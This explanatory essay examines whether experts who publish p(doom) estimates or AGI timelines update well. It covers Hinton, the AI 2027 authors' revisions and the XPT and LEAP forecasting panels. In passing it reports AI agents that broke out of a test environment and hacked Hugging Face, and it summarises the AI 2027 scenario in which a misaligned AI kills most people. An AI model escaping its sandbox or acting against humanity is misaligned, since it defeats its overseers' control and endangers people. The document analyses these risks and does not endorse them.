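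Others who dislike the practice have different reasons, which could all be true even if everyone who published a p(doom) updated perfectly. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, writes that people make forecasts for many purposes besides accuracy, including small talk, attention and reputation. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tried to make pundits accountable by having them forecast something measurable by a fixed date and then waiting. Harford calls this "not wholly satisfactory" if the forecast is the death of everyone. He also worries that talk about AI distracts people from nuclear war and pandemics. Huang and Gold think the numbers lend false authority to guesses. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, declines to give a number because he isn't confident in it and thinks the habit of asking makes such figures seem more important than they are.

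### Arguments for giving one

Defenders reply that the alternatives are worse. A climate scientist and an AI researcher who thinks their own children will probably be killed may both say "high risk", but they mean very different things, and only a number makes the researcher's meaning clear. Asking for a number can also quickly reveal a disagreement. In a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy analyst Dean Ball, Tegmark put his p(doom) above 90% and Ball put his below 0.1%. Even rough figures would have shown that gap, which largely explained why they wanted different policies.

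Numbers also let people check whether their beliefs are consistent. Someone who gives a 10% chance of extinction by 2036 and a 5% chance by 2050 has made a mistake, which words like "worried" would have hidden. One commenter on Yudkowsky's remarks says he sees this benefit more clearly than any harm to thinking, and asks for a longer defence of the claim that numbers make thinking harder. Another thinks it would be crazy to discuss the risk of AI takeover without ever giving a bottom-line probability, though he finds probabilities under specific conditions more useful.

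The argument most relevant to updating is that a published number creates a record, but in practice the record has been poor. Hinton has used 10–20% for extinction within thirty years, extinction within a few decades, and loss of control with no stated timeframe, so a critic would have trouble finding two of his statements that conflict. One participant in the forum discussion suggested asking people what would change their p(doom) instead of what it is, which would at least give critics something to look for later.

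### What a steady number means

Hinton's record from December 2025 to August 2026 looks most like entrenchment. In December he told CNN that he was "more worried" than ever, in an interview titled *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton warns AI has 'progressed even faster than I thought'*. Eight months later he was still giving 10–20%. If his worry had grown, he may have kept the number because he was used to it.

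But Hinton may also have had little reason to raise his estimate in 2026. In the same CNN interview, reported in Ma (2025), *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton predicts 2026 will see the technology get even better*, he forecast that AI would keep improving and replace more workers. By Carlsmith's argument, progress that Hinton foresaw shouldn't have made him more pessimistic when it came. However, he also said in the December interview that AI had exceeded his expectations, which makes an unchanged estimate harder to explain.

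Good news might have offset some of the bad. In August 2025 Hinton proposed giving AI systems "maternal instincts" so that they would want to protect people, and he has said he is more optimistic than he was a year or two earlier about designing systems that care about us. But Fortune (2026) reports that in March 2026 he warned that the big technology companies had no meaningful plan for superintelligence. In October he pointed to AI agents that had broken out of a test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face, which would have been science fiction a few years earlier. If his hopes for maternal AI halved his estimate of the odds of catastrophe and the other news doubled it, the estimate would be unchanged. Hinton hasn't published how he weighed these developments, so this explanation is hard to refute and could fit almost any sequence of events.

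The vagueness of the number is a better-supported explanation. Hinton has repeatedly called his number a guess, and his range is wide enough that he could update substantially without leaving it. Christiano has said his answers can vary between 33% and 66% from day to day, which suggests that even careful people can't measure their own credence to within ten points. With that much noise, no one could tell whether stating a number publicly had kept one person's estimate from moving by three or four points.

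People can also be slow to update for reasons unrelated to having published a number. Gowers (2026), *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, describes how the mathematician Timothy Gowers avoided thinking about the subject. He feared that if he came to believe in a 30% chance of extinction within five years, he couldn't look his baby grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce it. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, never released, in which he raised what he now considers beginner's objections. He began to take the risk more seriously only in 2026, after agreeing to advise a new AI safety institute and reading up on the arguments. He had never published an estimate, and he still gives none because he is too uncertain. He was reluctant because he would have felt obliged to act on the belief, and an expert with a famous p(doom)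 could be reluctant for the same reason and appear to be defending the number.

These experts' public statements include one possible case of entrenchment, Hinton's, and at least two cases of people changing their minds. Hinton shortened his timetable by decades, and Christiano announced that he had become more worried. Both moved towards more alarm, which is easier for someone already known for giving warnings. A harder test would be whether a well-known pessimist updates on good news, or a sceptic such as LeCun on bad news, with the event and deadline fixed in advance. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, come closer to meeting those conditions because they have dated their forecasts and explained their revisions.

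## The AI 2027 authors and their repeated public revisions

On 3 April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander et al., 2025), a detailed story about how AI might overtake humanity. In the story, a company called OpenBrain automates coding in early 2027 and has AI far better than the best humans at every mental task by the end of that year. Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote two endings. In the one they thought more likely, OpenBrain keeps racing against China, and in 2030 its misaligned AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and aligns its AI, and people survive.

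Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland mostly publish dates rather than p(doom). They usually give a median, the date by which they think a milestone has a 50% chance of being reached. A forecaster who moves their forecast for powerful AI from 2027 to 2030 expects people to have three more years to learn to control it, but may keep the same p(doom) if they doubt that people will use the time well. The dates are still worth following, because both men have given numbers for years and usually explained why they changed them.

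The two men have used several milestones, and switching from one to another can look like a change of mind. An automated coder is AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. A superhuman AI researcher is good enough that the company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They use AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks.

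### Medians since 2021

The earlier AGI dates below come from *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a history compiled in early 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario. The later rows come from the group's 2026 updates.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | AGI | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | AGI | 2029, then 2027 by December | 2050 |
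| January 2024 | AGI | 2027 | 2038 |
| Winter 2024–25 | AGI | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | Later than 2028 |
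| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Between 2021 and April 2025, Lifland moved his forecast date for AGI 29 years earlier. In 2021 he distrusted short timelines because he thought people who go into AI safety are selected for believing in them. In July 2022 he wrote that he and other forecasters had "badly underestimated" progress on two benchmarks, and he moved his median a decade earlier. He later attributed the change to faster progress than he expected, an early version of the team's own forecasting model, and time spent around people with shorter timelines, a social influence that in this case sped up a revision.

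Kokotajlo kept his forecast at 2027 from December 2022 to January 2025, then moved it to 2028 two months before publishing *AI 2027*. He said that Lifland and a colleague had convinced him with an argument about the gap between benchmarks and real work, though he suspected that it persuaded him because a slowdown in pre-training had already shaped his intuitions.

Since 2018, Kokotajlo has changed his forecast date about eleven times and reversed direction only twice. By Nordhaus's test, repeated changes in the same direction suggest underreaction. But the record is too inconsistent to apply the test properly. The team worked out the oldest medians from probabilities he had given for 2040, his 2020 figure was for a "point of no return" instead of AGI, and the latest changes are to his dates for AI researchers and coders. A median date also automatically moves later with each year that passes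 without AGI.

### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

Both men pushed their dates back during 2025, partly because they found fault with their own work. By the end of the year they had a new model of how AI would speed up AI research. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reported that improvements since April had moved the median for full coding automation by roughly 3–5 years, and that better modelling had changed the team's views more than new evidence had. Public commitment might hinder this kind of revision more than most, because the forecaster has to admit that the earlier model was bad and can't point to news as the reason for the change.

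Three months later, the revisions changed direction. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their AGI medians also moved about a year and a half earlier. The main evidence was a measurement of AI models' "time horizon" by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for the longest coding tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the horizon he required of an automated coder from three years to one, because a new Anthropic model had impressed him. He listed this change separately so readers could reject it and keep the rest.

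The next update moved the dates only slightly. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two ways of forecasting when the automated coder will arrive, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. They said this made them feel somewhat more confident.

That confidence lasted less than three months. On 5 November 2026 METR published the results of an eleven-week investigation inside Anthropic. It estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Five days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI alone was now making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, five months ahead of the scenario. In August, even under their most aggressive model,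 Kokotajlo's, this had less than a 4% chance. All the authors now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown.

The November update also gave a probability for a fixed event and deadline, which makes it easier to compare with earlier statements. Early in 2026, Lifland thought Kokotajlo still gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. In November the authors' probabilities ranged from 35% to 65%. To move from 20% to 35%, Kokotajlo would have needed evidence about 2.2 times as likely if AGI was coming by then as if it wasn't. To reach 65%, he would have needed evidence about 7.4 times as likely. So he revised substantially within a year, wherever in that range he ended up.

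### The press and the January revision

When the new model came out, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had backed down. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The AI Futures Project replied that this article and others in the Independent, Inc. and the Daily Mirror contained substantial errors, and it made some of the same complaints about the Washington Post.

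According to the AI 2027 team, some reporters wrongly implied that it had been confident of a 2027 arrival. They also compared its old most likely year with a new median or a model output, which made the shift look bigger. They attributed Lifland's dates to Kokotajlo because the model's website displayed Lifland's settings by default. A label next to the graphs named Lifland, but the team later switched the default to Kokotajlo's settings. It also admitted that it hadn't reported its old medians or new most likely year very prominently.

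In a like-for-like comparison, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030, or about two and a half years. In October 2026, after the correction, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) still reported the exaggerated shift of seven years, from 2027 to 2034, and attributed it to slow progress and limits to scaling. By then, Kokotajlo had twice moved his forecast earlier.

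Reporters treated the move to earlier dates as a retraction too. 凤凰网 headlined its Chinese report on the November update *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), meaning that a former OpenAI researcher has changed his story. Croxton (2026) used the title *‘I was seriously wrong’* for an article about experts who think superintelligence could arrive within a year.

When Kokotajlo and Lifland revised in public, the main problem was that people misquoted them and they had to spend time on corrections. They still revised again in April, in a post that opened with "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Being misquoted could easily deter an expert who has no blog to reply on, or whose company's press office wants to avoid headlines. Nobody has measured how often that happens, because an expert who decides against revising leaves no record.

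### A title that couldn't move

Another complaint was that the scenario kept its name after its lead author had changed his median. One critic pointed out in an online discussion that the page had no banner stating that the authors no longer endorsed it, and that its web address still contained 2027. On 22 November 2025 the authors added a note to the scenario explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication, and that their medians had been somewhat later.

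A forecaster's most likely year can be earlier than their median. If someone gives a 20% chance to 2027, 15% each to 2028 and 2029, and spreads the other 50% thinly over later decades, their most likely year is 2027 but their median is the end of 2029. The reply is therefore sound, although few people would infer this distinction from a title.

In episode 50 of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Lifland gave a more practical reason. When the team began writing in 2024, Kokotajlo's median was about 2027. It had slipped by the time they published, but moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work, so they left it. The effort already put into the story was enough to make the published date lag behind Kokotajlo's estimate, without anyone needing to defend the old view. Lifland also said that the title led people to focus on the date more than the team had expected. Kokotajlo's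 median was 2028 when *AI 2027* was published and had moved to 2030 before Christmas.

### Updating on a schedule, and marking their own work

In April 2026 the team announced a tentative plan to update its forecasts every quarter. This could make revising easier, because readers who expect a new number every three months have less reason to treat a change as an admission of error. But the schedule slipped. Other projects delayed the second-quarter update until mid-August, and METR's report prompted the November one. The team has kept revising its forecasts, but nobody can tell how much the plan contributed, because team members were publicly changing their dates long before they had one.

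They also grade the scenario against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) concluded in February that measurable quantities were progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. For example, they had expected the best score on a standard coding benchmark to reach 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue, however, slightly beat their forecast, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion. By July they had raised the overall estimate to 75%, and in August they put it at 70–90%, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them.

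Small choices of method affect these grades. METR's coding time horizon grew at 1.04 times the predicted pace when compared with a typical run of the team's original model, but at 0.66 times when compared with the curve the team had published, which contained an error. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories raised the February result from about 65% to 75% or 84%. In August the authors wondered whether they should have chosen a different measure of public attention to AI, which was their worst miss. They may be right that the survey they used is a poor measure, but they had a reason to look for faults in it because it disagreed with their prediction, so an outsider would be a better judge of such cases.

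Outsiders can at least check the model itself, because its website lets anyone enter their own assumptions and see the resulting dates. The team has also offered prizes for rival scenarios and paid a critic who found errors. Lifland told AXRP that a critic named Peter Johnson had helped him find problems in the original timelines model, and that he had changed it further after a long critique by a blogger who writes as titotal. He disagreed with titotal about the value of such forecasting but accepted some of the technical objections. The corrections were inconvenient for him because they helped move his AGI median from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, when the scenario was three months old and getting far more attention than he had expected.

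### Choosing the assumptions

A published model can also hide entrenchment, because its authors choose the inputs. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues admitted that they might have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views" when they chose their estimates. They had tried not to look at the results first, except that Lifland saw a simplified version's predictions before he set his own figures for how much AI speeds up programmers.

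Kokotajlo was struck that three ways of forecasting when the automated coder would arrive gave nearly the same date, and he became somewhat more confident as a result. He said he had guessed the inputs without working out where they would lead. But he had guessed the inputs for all three methods, so if he already expected coding automation in 2028, he might have found inputs that gave 2028 more plausible each time. The three answers would then agree without being independent. One test would be to have someone who expects AGI in 2050 choose the inputs for all three methods and see whether the dates still agree.

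Lifland's adjustments show how hard it is to tell good judgment from attachment to an old view. The team's first model predicted a superhuman coder by December 2028. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines a superhuman coder as AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. Lifland distrusted the model and predicted 2030 instead. In August 2026 he wrote that he was glad he had, because 2030 now looked more accurate. In November he and his colleagues expected an AI researcher in 2027, a milestone that also requires the AI to handle all of a leading company's coding.

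The August post also changed what the dates mean. The team's documentation had implied that its forecasts allowed for government intervention and other deliberate slowdowns, but the authors had hardly thought about it, and some had assumed the opposite. They made every forecast from then on conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. Some of the difference between the January and November dates may therefore come from the new condition. Under that condition, the forecasts also could not be scored if the international pause the authors are calling for succeeded.

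### Too fast or too slow in November

Critics disagreed about whether people who revised after METR's report were underreacting or overreacting. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thought many of them should have made much of the change months earlier. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he asked why anyone had needed three people from METR before believing what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their internal progress. But he also worried that some were now going too far, and he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%.

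*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argued that people were updating too quickly. METR's evidence was about automating AI research, and people with long timelines mostly doubt the next step, from AI that is superb at AI research to AI that is superb at everything. Tadepalli also thought AI was getting too much credit for Anthropic's acceleration. Staff in informal polls had reported working up to 12 times faster, but when OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the latest models, their answers implied a speed-up of about 1.3 times. Faster growth in computing power for experiments might explain much of the rest. Tadepalli had recently published an explainer largely endorsing METR's findings, so this was also a public reversal.

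The AI 2027 team's return to 2027 might look like loyalty to a famous title. The team even wrote in its update's headline that the intelligence explosion looks like coming in 2027 "after all". An entrenched forecaster would quickly accept evidence that restored the original date, and some of METR's evidence was easy to read either way because Anthropic had removed most of the material that METR considered most useful for judging its main conclusions. But people with no stake in the title moved too. Mowshowitz reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that Paul Christiano sees a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months. The 2025 revisions are better evidence against entrenchment, because the team was then moving away from the date that had made it well known.

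### Dates and p(doom)

Kokotajlo's p(doom) is harder to follow than his AGI dates. In June 2024, he told the New York Times that he put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%. The team's history of its forecasts covers AGI medians, for which it has the most past data, but not p(doom). Without later figures for the same event, nobody can tell whether he revised his p(doom) as readily as his dates.

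There are reasons to expect p(doom) to change less than the forecast date. New measurements of coding ability arrive every few weeks, and the model turns them into a date, but no model turns them into a p(doom). A change of date also affects p(doom) only to the extent that extra time would help. If Kokotajlo thought that governments and companies would waste the years between 2027 and 2030, he could consistently have kept 70% throughout. If he thought that those years might be enough to solve alignment, his p(doom) should have fallen in 2025 and risen again in 2026. Unless he says which he believes, no one can fairly accuse him of being slow to update.

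Lifland told AXRP that if a misaligned AI were in control, he puts the chance that it would kill all humans at less than 50%, because keeping people alive would take so little of its resources. He said many of his co-authors were close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. He could lower his estimate to 10% without changing his p(doom), which also covers outcomes other than extinction.

### How far the example goes

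Kokotajlo and Lifland show that experts can stake their reputations on a forecast and still revise it by years, in both directions, within eighteen months. Their revisions don't establish whether publishing made them quicker or slower to update, because nobody knows what they would have believed had they kept quiet. They are also unusual because they chose forecasting as a job and readers admire them partly for changing their minds. A chief executive or the head of a laboratory would get less credit for doing the same.

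The team members also share a model, data and office conversations, so their revisions are closer to one case than to five. They still disagree. A reader of the AI Futures Project blog found it odd that Kokotajlo and Lifland publish separate forecasts and asked whether they were failing to persuade each other. Their AGI medians were 31 years apart in 2021, three years apart in April 2025 and four in January 2026. Most of the convergence came from Lifland moving towards Kokotajlo, the better-known forecaster, which could reflect good arguments or deference. Testing whether these two revise more or less than other experts would require forecasts of the same events from people who were not publishing under their own names, such as the expert panel that researchers surveyed over the same period.

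## Two expert panels on AI risk, in 2022 and 2025–2026

The Forecasting Research Institute, a research group that Philip Tetlock helps to run, has collected forecasts about AI from two large panels, one in a 2022 tournament and the other in a monthly survey that began in 2025. The organisers know who gave each forecast but report the results by group, so the forecasts aren't published under the members' own names. If a public reputation makes experts slow to update, the members of these panels should find updating easier than Hinton or Amodei does.

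### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, 169 people in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) estimated how likely AI, nuclear war, disease and other threats were to cause a global catastrophe or human extinction. About half were superforecasters, people with top records in past forecasting tournaments. The rest were experts, mostly specialists in one of the threats.

Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, described the procedure to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made their forecasts without seeing anyone else's. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise their forecasts. In the third stage, the organisers merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. In the fourth, each team read the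 other teams' forecasts. Participants explained their reasoning in writing throughout, producing more than five million words. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations had been most useful, and the winners received cash prizes.

The organisers also spent about six months defining the events. A participant who went from 6% to 3% had therefore revised an estimate of the same event with the same deadline, whereas the estimates that newspapers compare rarely share an event and a deadline.

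At the start, the median AI expert gave a 6% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.5%. By the end, the figures were 3% and 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6 only because the experts' median fell; the superforecasters' median also fell slightly, moving away from the experts'. The experts' estimate went from 12 times the superforecasters' to about 8 times. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, "few minds were changed", even among the most active participants.

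That summary may seem odd, since the experts' median had halved. By Bayes' rule, going from 6% to 3% takes evidence about twice as likely if humanity survives AI as if it doesn't, which is a respectable update for four months of discussion. But Karger puts little weight on the drop. It is statistically significant only if the forecasts were independent, and participants had been reading each other's arguments for weeks. He adds that news about AI safety during those months might have reassured the experts. One reader of the announcement also pointed out that 51% of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If the most worried experts were the most likely to leave, the median could have fallen without anyone changing their mind.

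### Who was watching

Few people outside the tournament could have noticed a participant changing a forecast. The first forecasts were private. Teammates could read the later ones, but one participant recalled those teammates as a dozen "mostly anonymous usernames". The Institute's announcement gives group medians, not forecasts by named people. A superforecaster who moved from 0.5% to 5% would not have contradicted a headline or alarmed investors. Fear of looking inconsistent in public can't be the main reason so few people moved, unless that participant's memory is badly wrong about the teams.

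The participants were still committed in weaker ways. All of them had made at least a private commitment by writing down a number and defending it in writing, and their teammates were a small audience with votes to give. The prizes were for arguing well, not for conceding a point. One participant wondered whether strong team identities had encouraged "tribal stubbornness". In the same discussion, an Institute employee, writing in a personal capacity, said that most of the experts had arrived with considered views, and some may have published them. The tournament is therefore good evidence that the headline-reading public was not the cause, but much weaker evidence about entrenchment in general.

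### Why so few people moved

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their beliefs, and do so more freely when nobody can soon show they were wrong. In support, they note that the participants most convinced of AI risk gave extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

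If this is right, a forecast for 2100 exposes the forecaster to too little embarrassment. Publishing a p(doom) wouldn't help, because the forecaster would feel pressure to stay consistent with a number that an audience can remember but can't score.

But both observations have more innocent explanations. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only once it is far more capable should give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. And people often assume others think as they do, whether or not they have been selective about evidence.

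Participants gave more mundane reasons. One spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics, then often waited more than a week for feedback and by then had forgotten the reasoning behind it. This participant also found other people's notes hasty and hard to read. Damien Laird wrote that he had often changed his mind in conversation but wasn't sure he had ever done so in a comment thread, and had wanted to set up calls. Karger partly agrees. The organisers didn't require anyone to talk live, and nobody had the job of finding out why two people were stuck. He remembers experts citing the philosopher Toby Ord's published estimates of existential risk, and superforecasters asking why they should trust one philosopher's opinion. Neither side made any progress after that. On other questions, someone would point out a forgotten fact and the other person would update.

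Better conversations probably wouldn't have helped much. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues' later study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, brought 22 sceptics and worried experts together for 50 to 100 hours each, and they hardly converged either.

Participants may also have had little to learn from each other about the near future. Karger's team compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and found that their forecasts for the next few years hardly differed. When two people expect the same events, seeing those events gives neither a reason to move towards the other's view. The participants disagreed about the longer term. For example, the experts gave a 25% chance that world economic growth would exceed 15% in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2–3%.

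A separate survey of the public shows how easily such estimates can change when people learn nothing new about AI. Several hundred people gave a median probability of 2% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, which was between the experts' figure and the superforecasters'. The organisers then showed them eight or ten events with known small probabilities and asked again. The median fell to one in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. When the organisers removed the example with the smallest probability, several people chose the smallest remaining one. Karger can't say whether they were badly calibrated or were trying to express "very unlikely". His team hadn't tried this on experts. If experts are even slightly as sensitive to presentation, their beliefs look stable partly because they habitually answer in whole percentages.

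### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
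|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Multiplied together, the four ratios would favour the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. The true figure must be much lower, because all four results come from the same surge in language models and so aren't independent. Still, a superforecaster whose low p(doom) rested on an expectation of slow progress ought to have raised it after seeing these results.

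These results don't show whose p(doom) to trust. Accuracy on the 38 questions was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about long-term risk, so the worried and the unworried had about equally good records. Experts and superforecasters were also about equally accurate once the Institute included the other subjects. Both groups were far too optimistic about climate technology, for instance. They expected machines to remove 0.3 to 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

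Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat a formula that assumed nothing would change. Many of the questions were about unlikely events or slow trends, where expecting no change usually works. Anyone who spent years answering such questions would learn to distrust predictions of sudden change, whether or not they had a reputation to protect. That may be part of why skilled forecasters were slow to update on AI.

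### The panel that began in 2025

The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it can't show how its participants would have responded to later events. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is better suited to showing how experts respond over time. It began in June 2025 and asks its members five or six questions about once a month. The Institute plans to continue for at least three years and to repeat some questions so that it can track how individuals' answers change.

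*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's first 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Twelve had appeared on *Time* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Experts who answer every survey get $2,000 a year, and the Institute awards prizes for accuracy on questions that can be scored.

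The sample has some known biases. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common, made up 28% of respondents but 14% of invitees. Employees of the leading AI laboratories made up 8% of respondents but 18% of invitees. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for both imbalances, and their main results barely changed.

The panels publish forecasts by group, without names. Members can evidently publish their own, since at least one has. Only the organisers could notice if any of the other members changed their minds.

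### One question, asked twice

In the summer of 2025 the panel gave probabilities for how much AI will have affected society by 2040, on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at level 7 (a "technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 (of the century), agriculture at level 9 (of the millennium) and the rise of humans at level 10. The Forecasting Research Institute asked again between 20 April and 11 May 2026, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the average level each group expected.

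| Group | Summer 2025 | April–May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

An expert who moved 20 percentage points of probability up one level, for example from credit cards to electricity, would produce a rise of 0.20. Changes at the top of the scale were smaller. In 2025 the average expert gave AI a 32% chance of reaching level 9 or above. In 2026 the average was 35%, though the two samples weren't identical.

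Individuals moved more than the averages suggest. While 74% stayed within one point of their first answer, 15% rose and 11% fell by more than that. Everyone had lived through the same nine months of AI news, so if that news had caused most of the large changes, far more people should have gone up than down. Some of the movement must come from people reading the news in opposite ways, and some is probably random variation of the kind Christiano reported in himself. The 74% could also include people who changed their views substantially, since someone could shift 90 percentage points of probability from level 7 to level 8 and still be within one point of their first answer.

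The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts. They had started lower, so rapid progress should have surprised them more. In the 2022 tournament, they expected advanced AI in 2060, 14 years later than the experts did. In the 2026 survey, both groups estimated when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, assuming that happens this century. The median was 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts. The comparison is loose because the definitions and the experts differ, but superforecasters no longer seem to expect advanced AI later than experts do. Publicity can't easily explain why the superforecasters moved further, because the Institute published neither group's names.

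### Whether the update was too small

The panel underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. In 2025 the median LEAP expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The median expert also gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or greatly help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 had also expected such a result much later than it came, in about 2054.

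It would be unfair to judge the update of April and May 2026 by what happened in September, because panelists didn't yet know that AI would soon be solving famous problems. By May, they did know that FrontierMath scores were far ahead of expectations and that Anthropic had kept a new model, Mythos, from general release. But the question was also about society in 2040, and Todd notes that AI had not yet had large effects on economic output or employment, just as he and most forecasters had predicted. A panelist who thinks slow adoption will limit AI's impact could be astonished by a benchmark result and still have little reason to change their answer.

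A better sign of underreaction comes from another question in the same survey. Panelists forecast the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, on METR's measure. The record was an hour and a half when the survey opened. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Mythos. Nearly all the progress the panel had expected by December had happened within three weeks. The panelists had already seen AI beat their forecasts for months, and their new forecasts still look too low. However, this evidence comes from only one question and one unusually strong model.

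Todd's record suggests why people might make such mistakes without defending anything. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, is the member who has published his forecasts. He had expected a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026. He gives two reasons for his early errors. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and because he couldn't tell whether this would last, he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. On a logarithmic curve, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as a rise from 10% to 20%, but he had been expecting something more like 10% to 12%. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

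Before joining the panel, Todd had argued under his own name that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics had accused him of believing the industry's hype. If he had been protecting that position, he should have predicted progress that was too fast, but most of his wrong forecasts were too slow. Admitting this did him little harm, however, because it made his original article look cautious. He also chose which forecasts to revisit. A sceptic's review of forecasts that had turned out too low would be a more demanding test.

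By Todd's count, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, researchers did somewhat better, and the heads of AI companies were the most accurate, though slightly too optimistic. Developments they predicted within six months usually took six to eighteen. Their forecasts are also the most public. Publicity may not be why they were accurate, since they could see unreleased models and had commercial reasons for optimism, which happened to suit a period of fast progress. But their record is evidence against the idea that forecasters with the biggest audiences are the least accurate.

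### Catastrophe forecasts in June 2026

Silver's scale measures impact, whether good or bad. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, LEAP asked its panelists about catastrophe, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports their answers. A catastrophe here means that, within a five-year period, AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the people alive. Panelists gave separate probabilities for a world in which AI is still a capable assistant in 2030 and one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

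| Catastrophe by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

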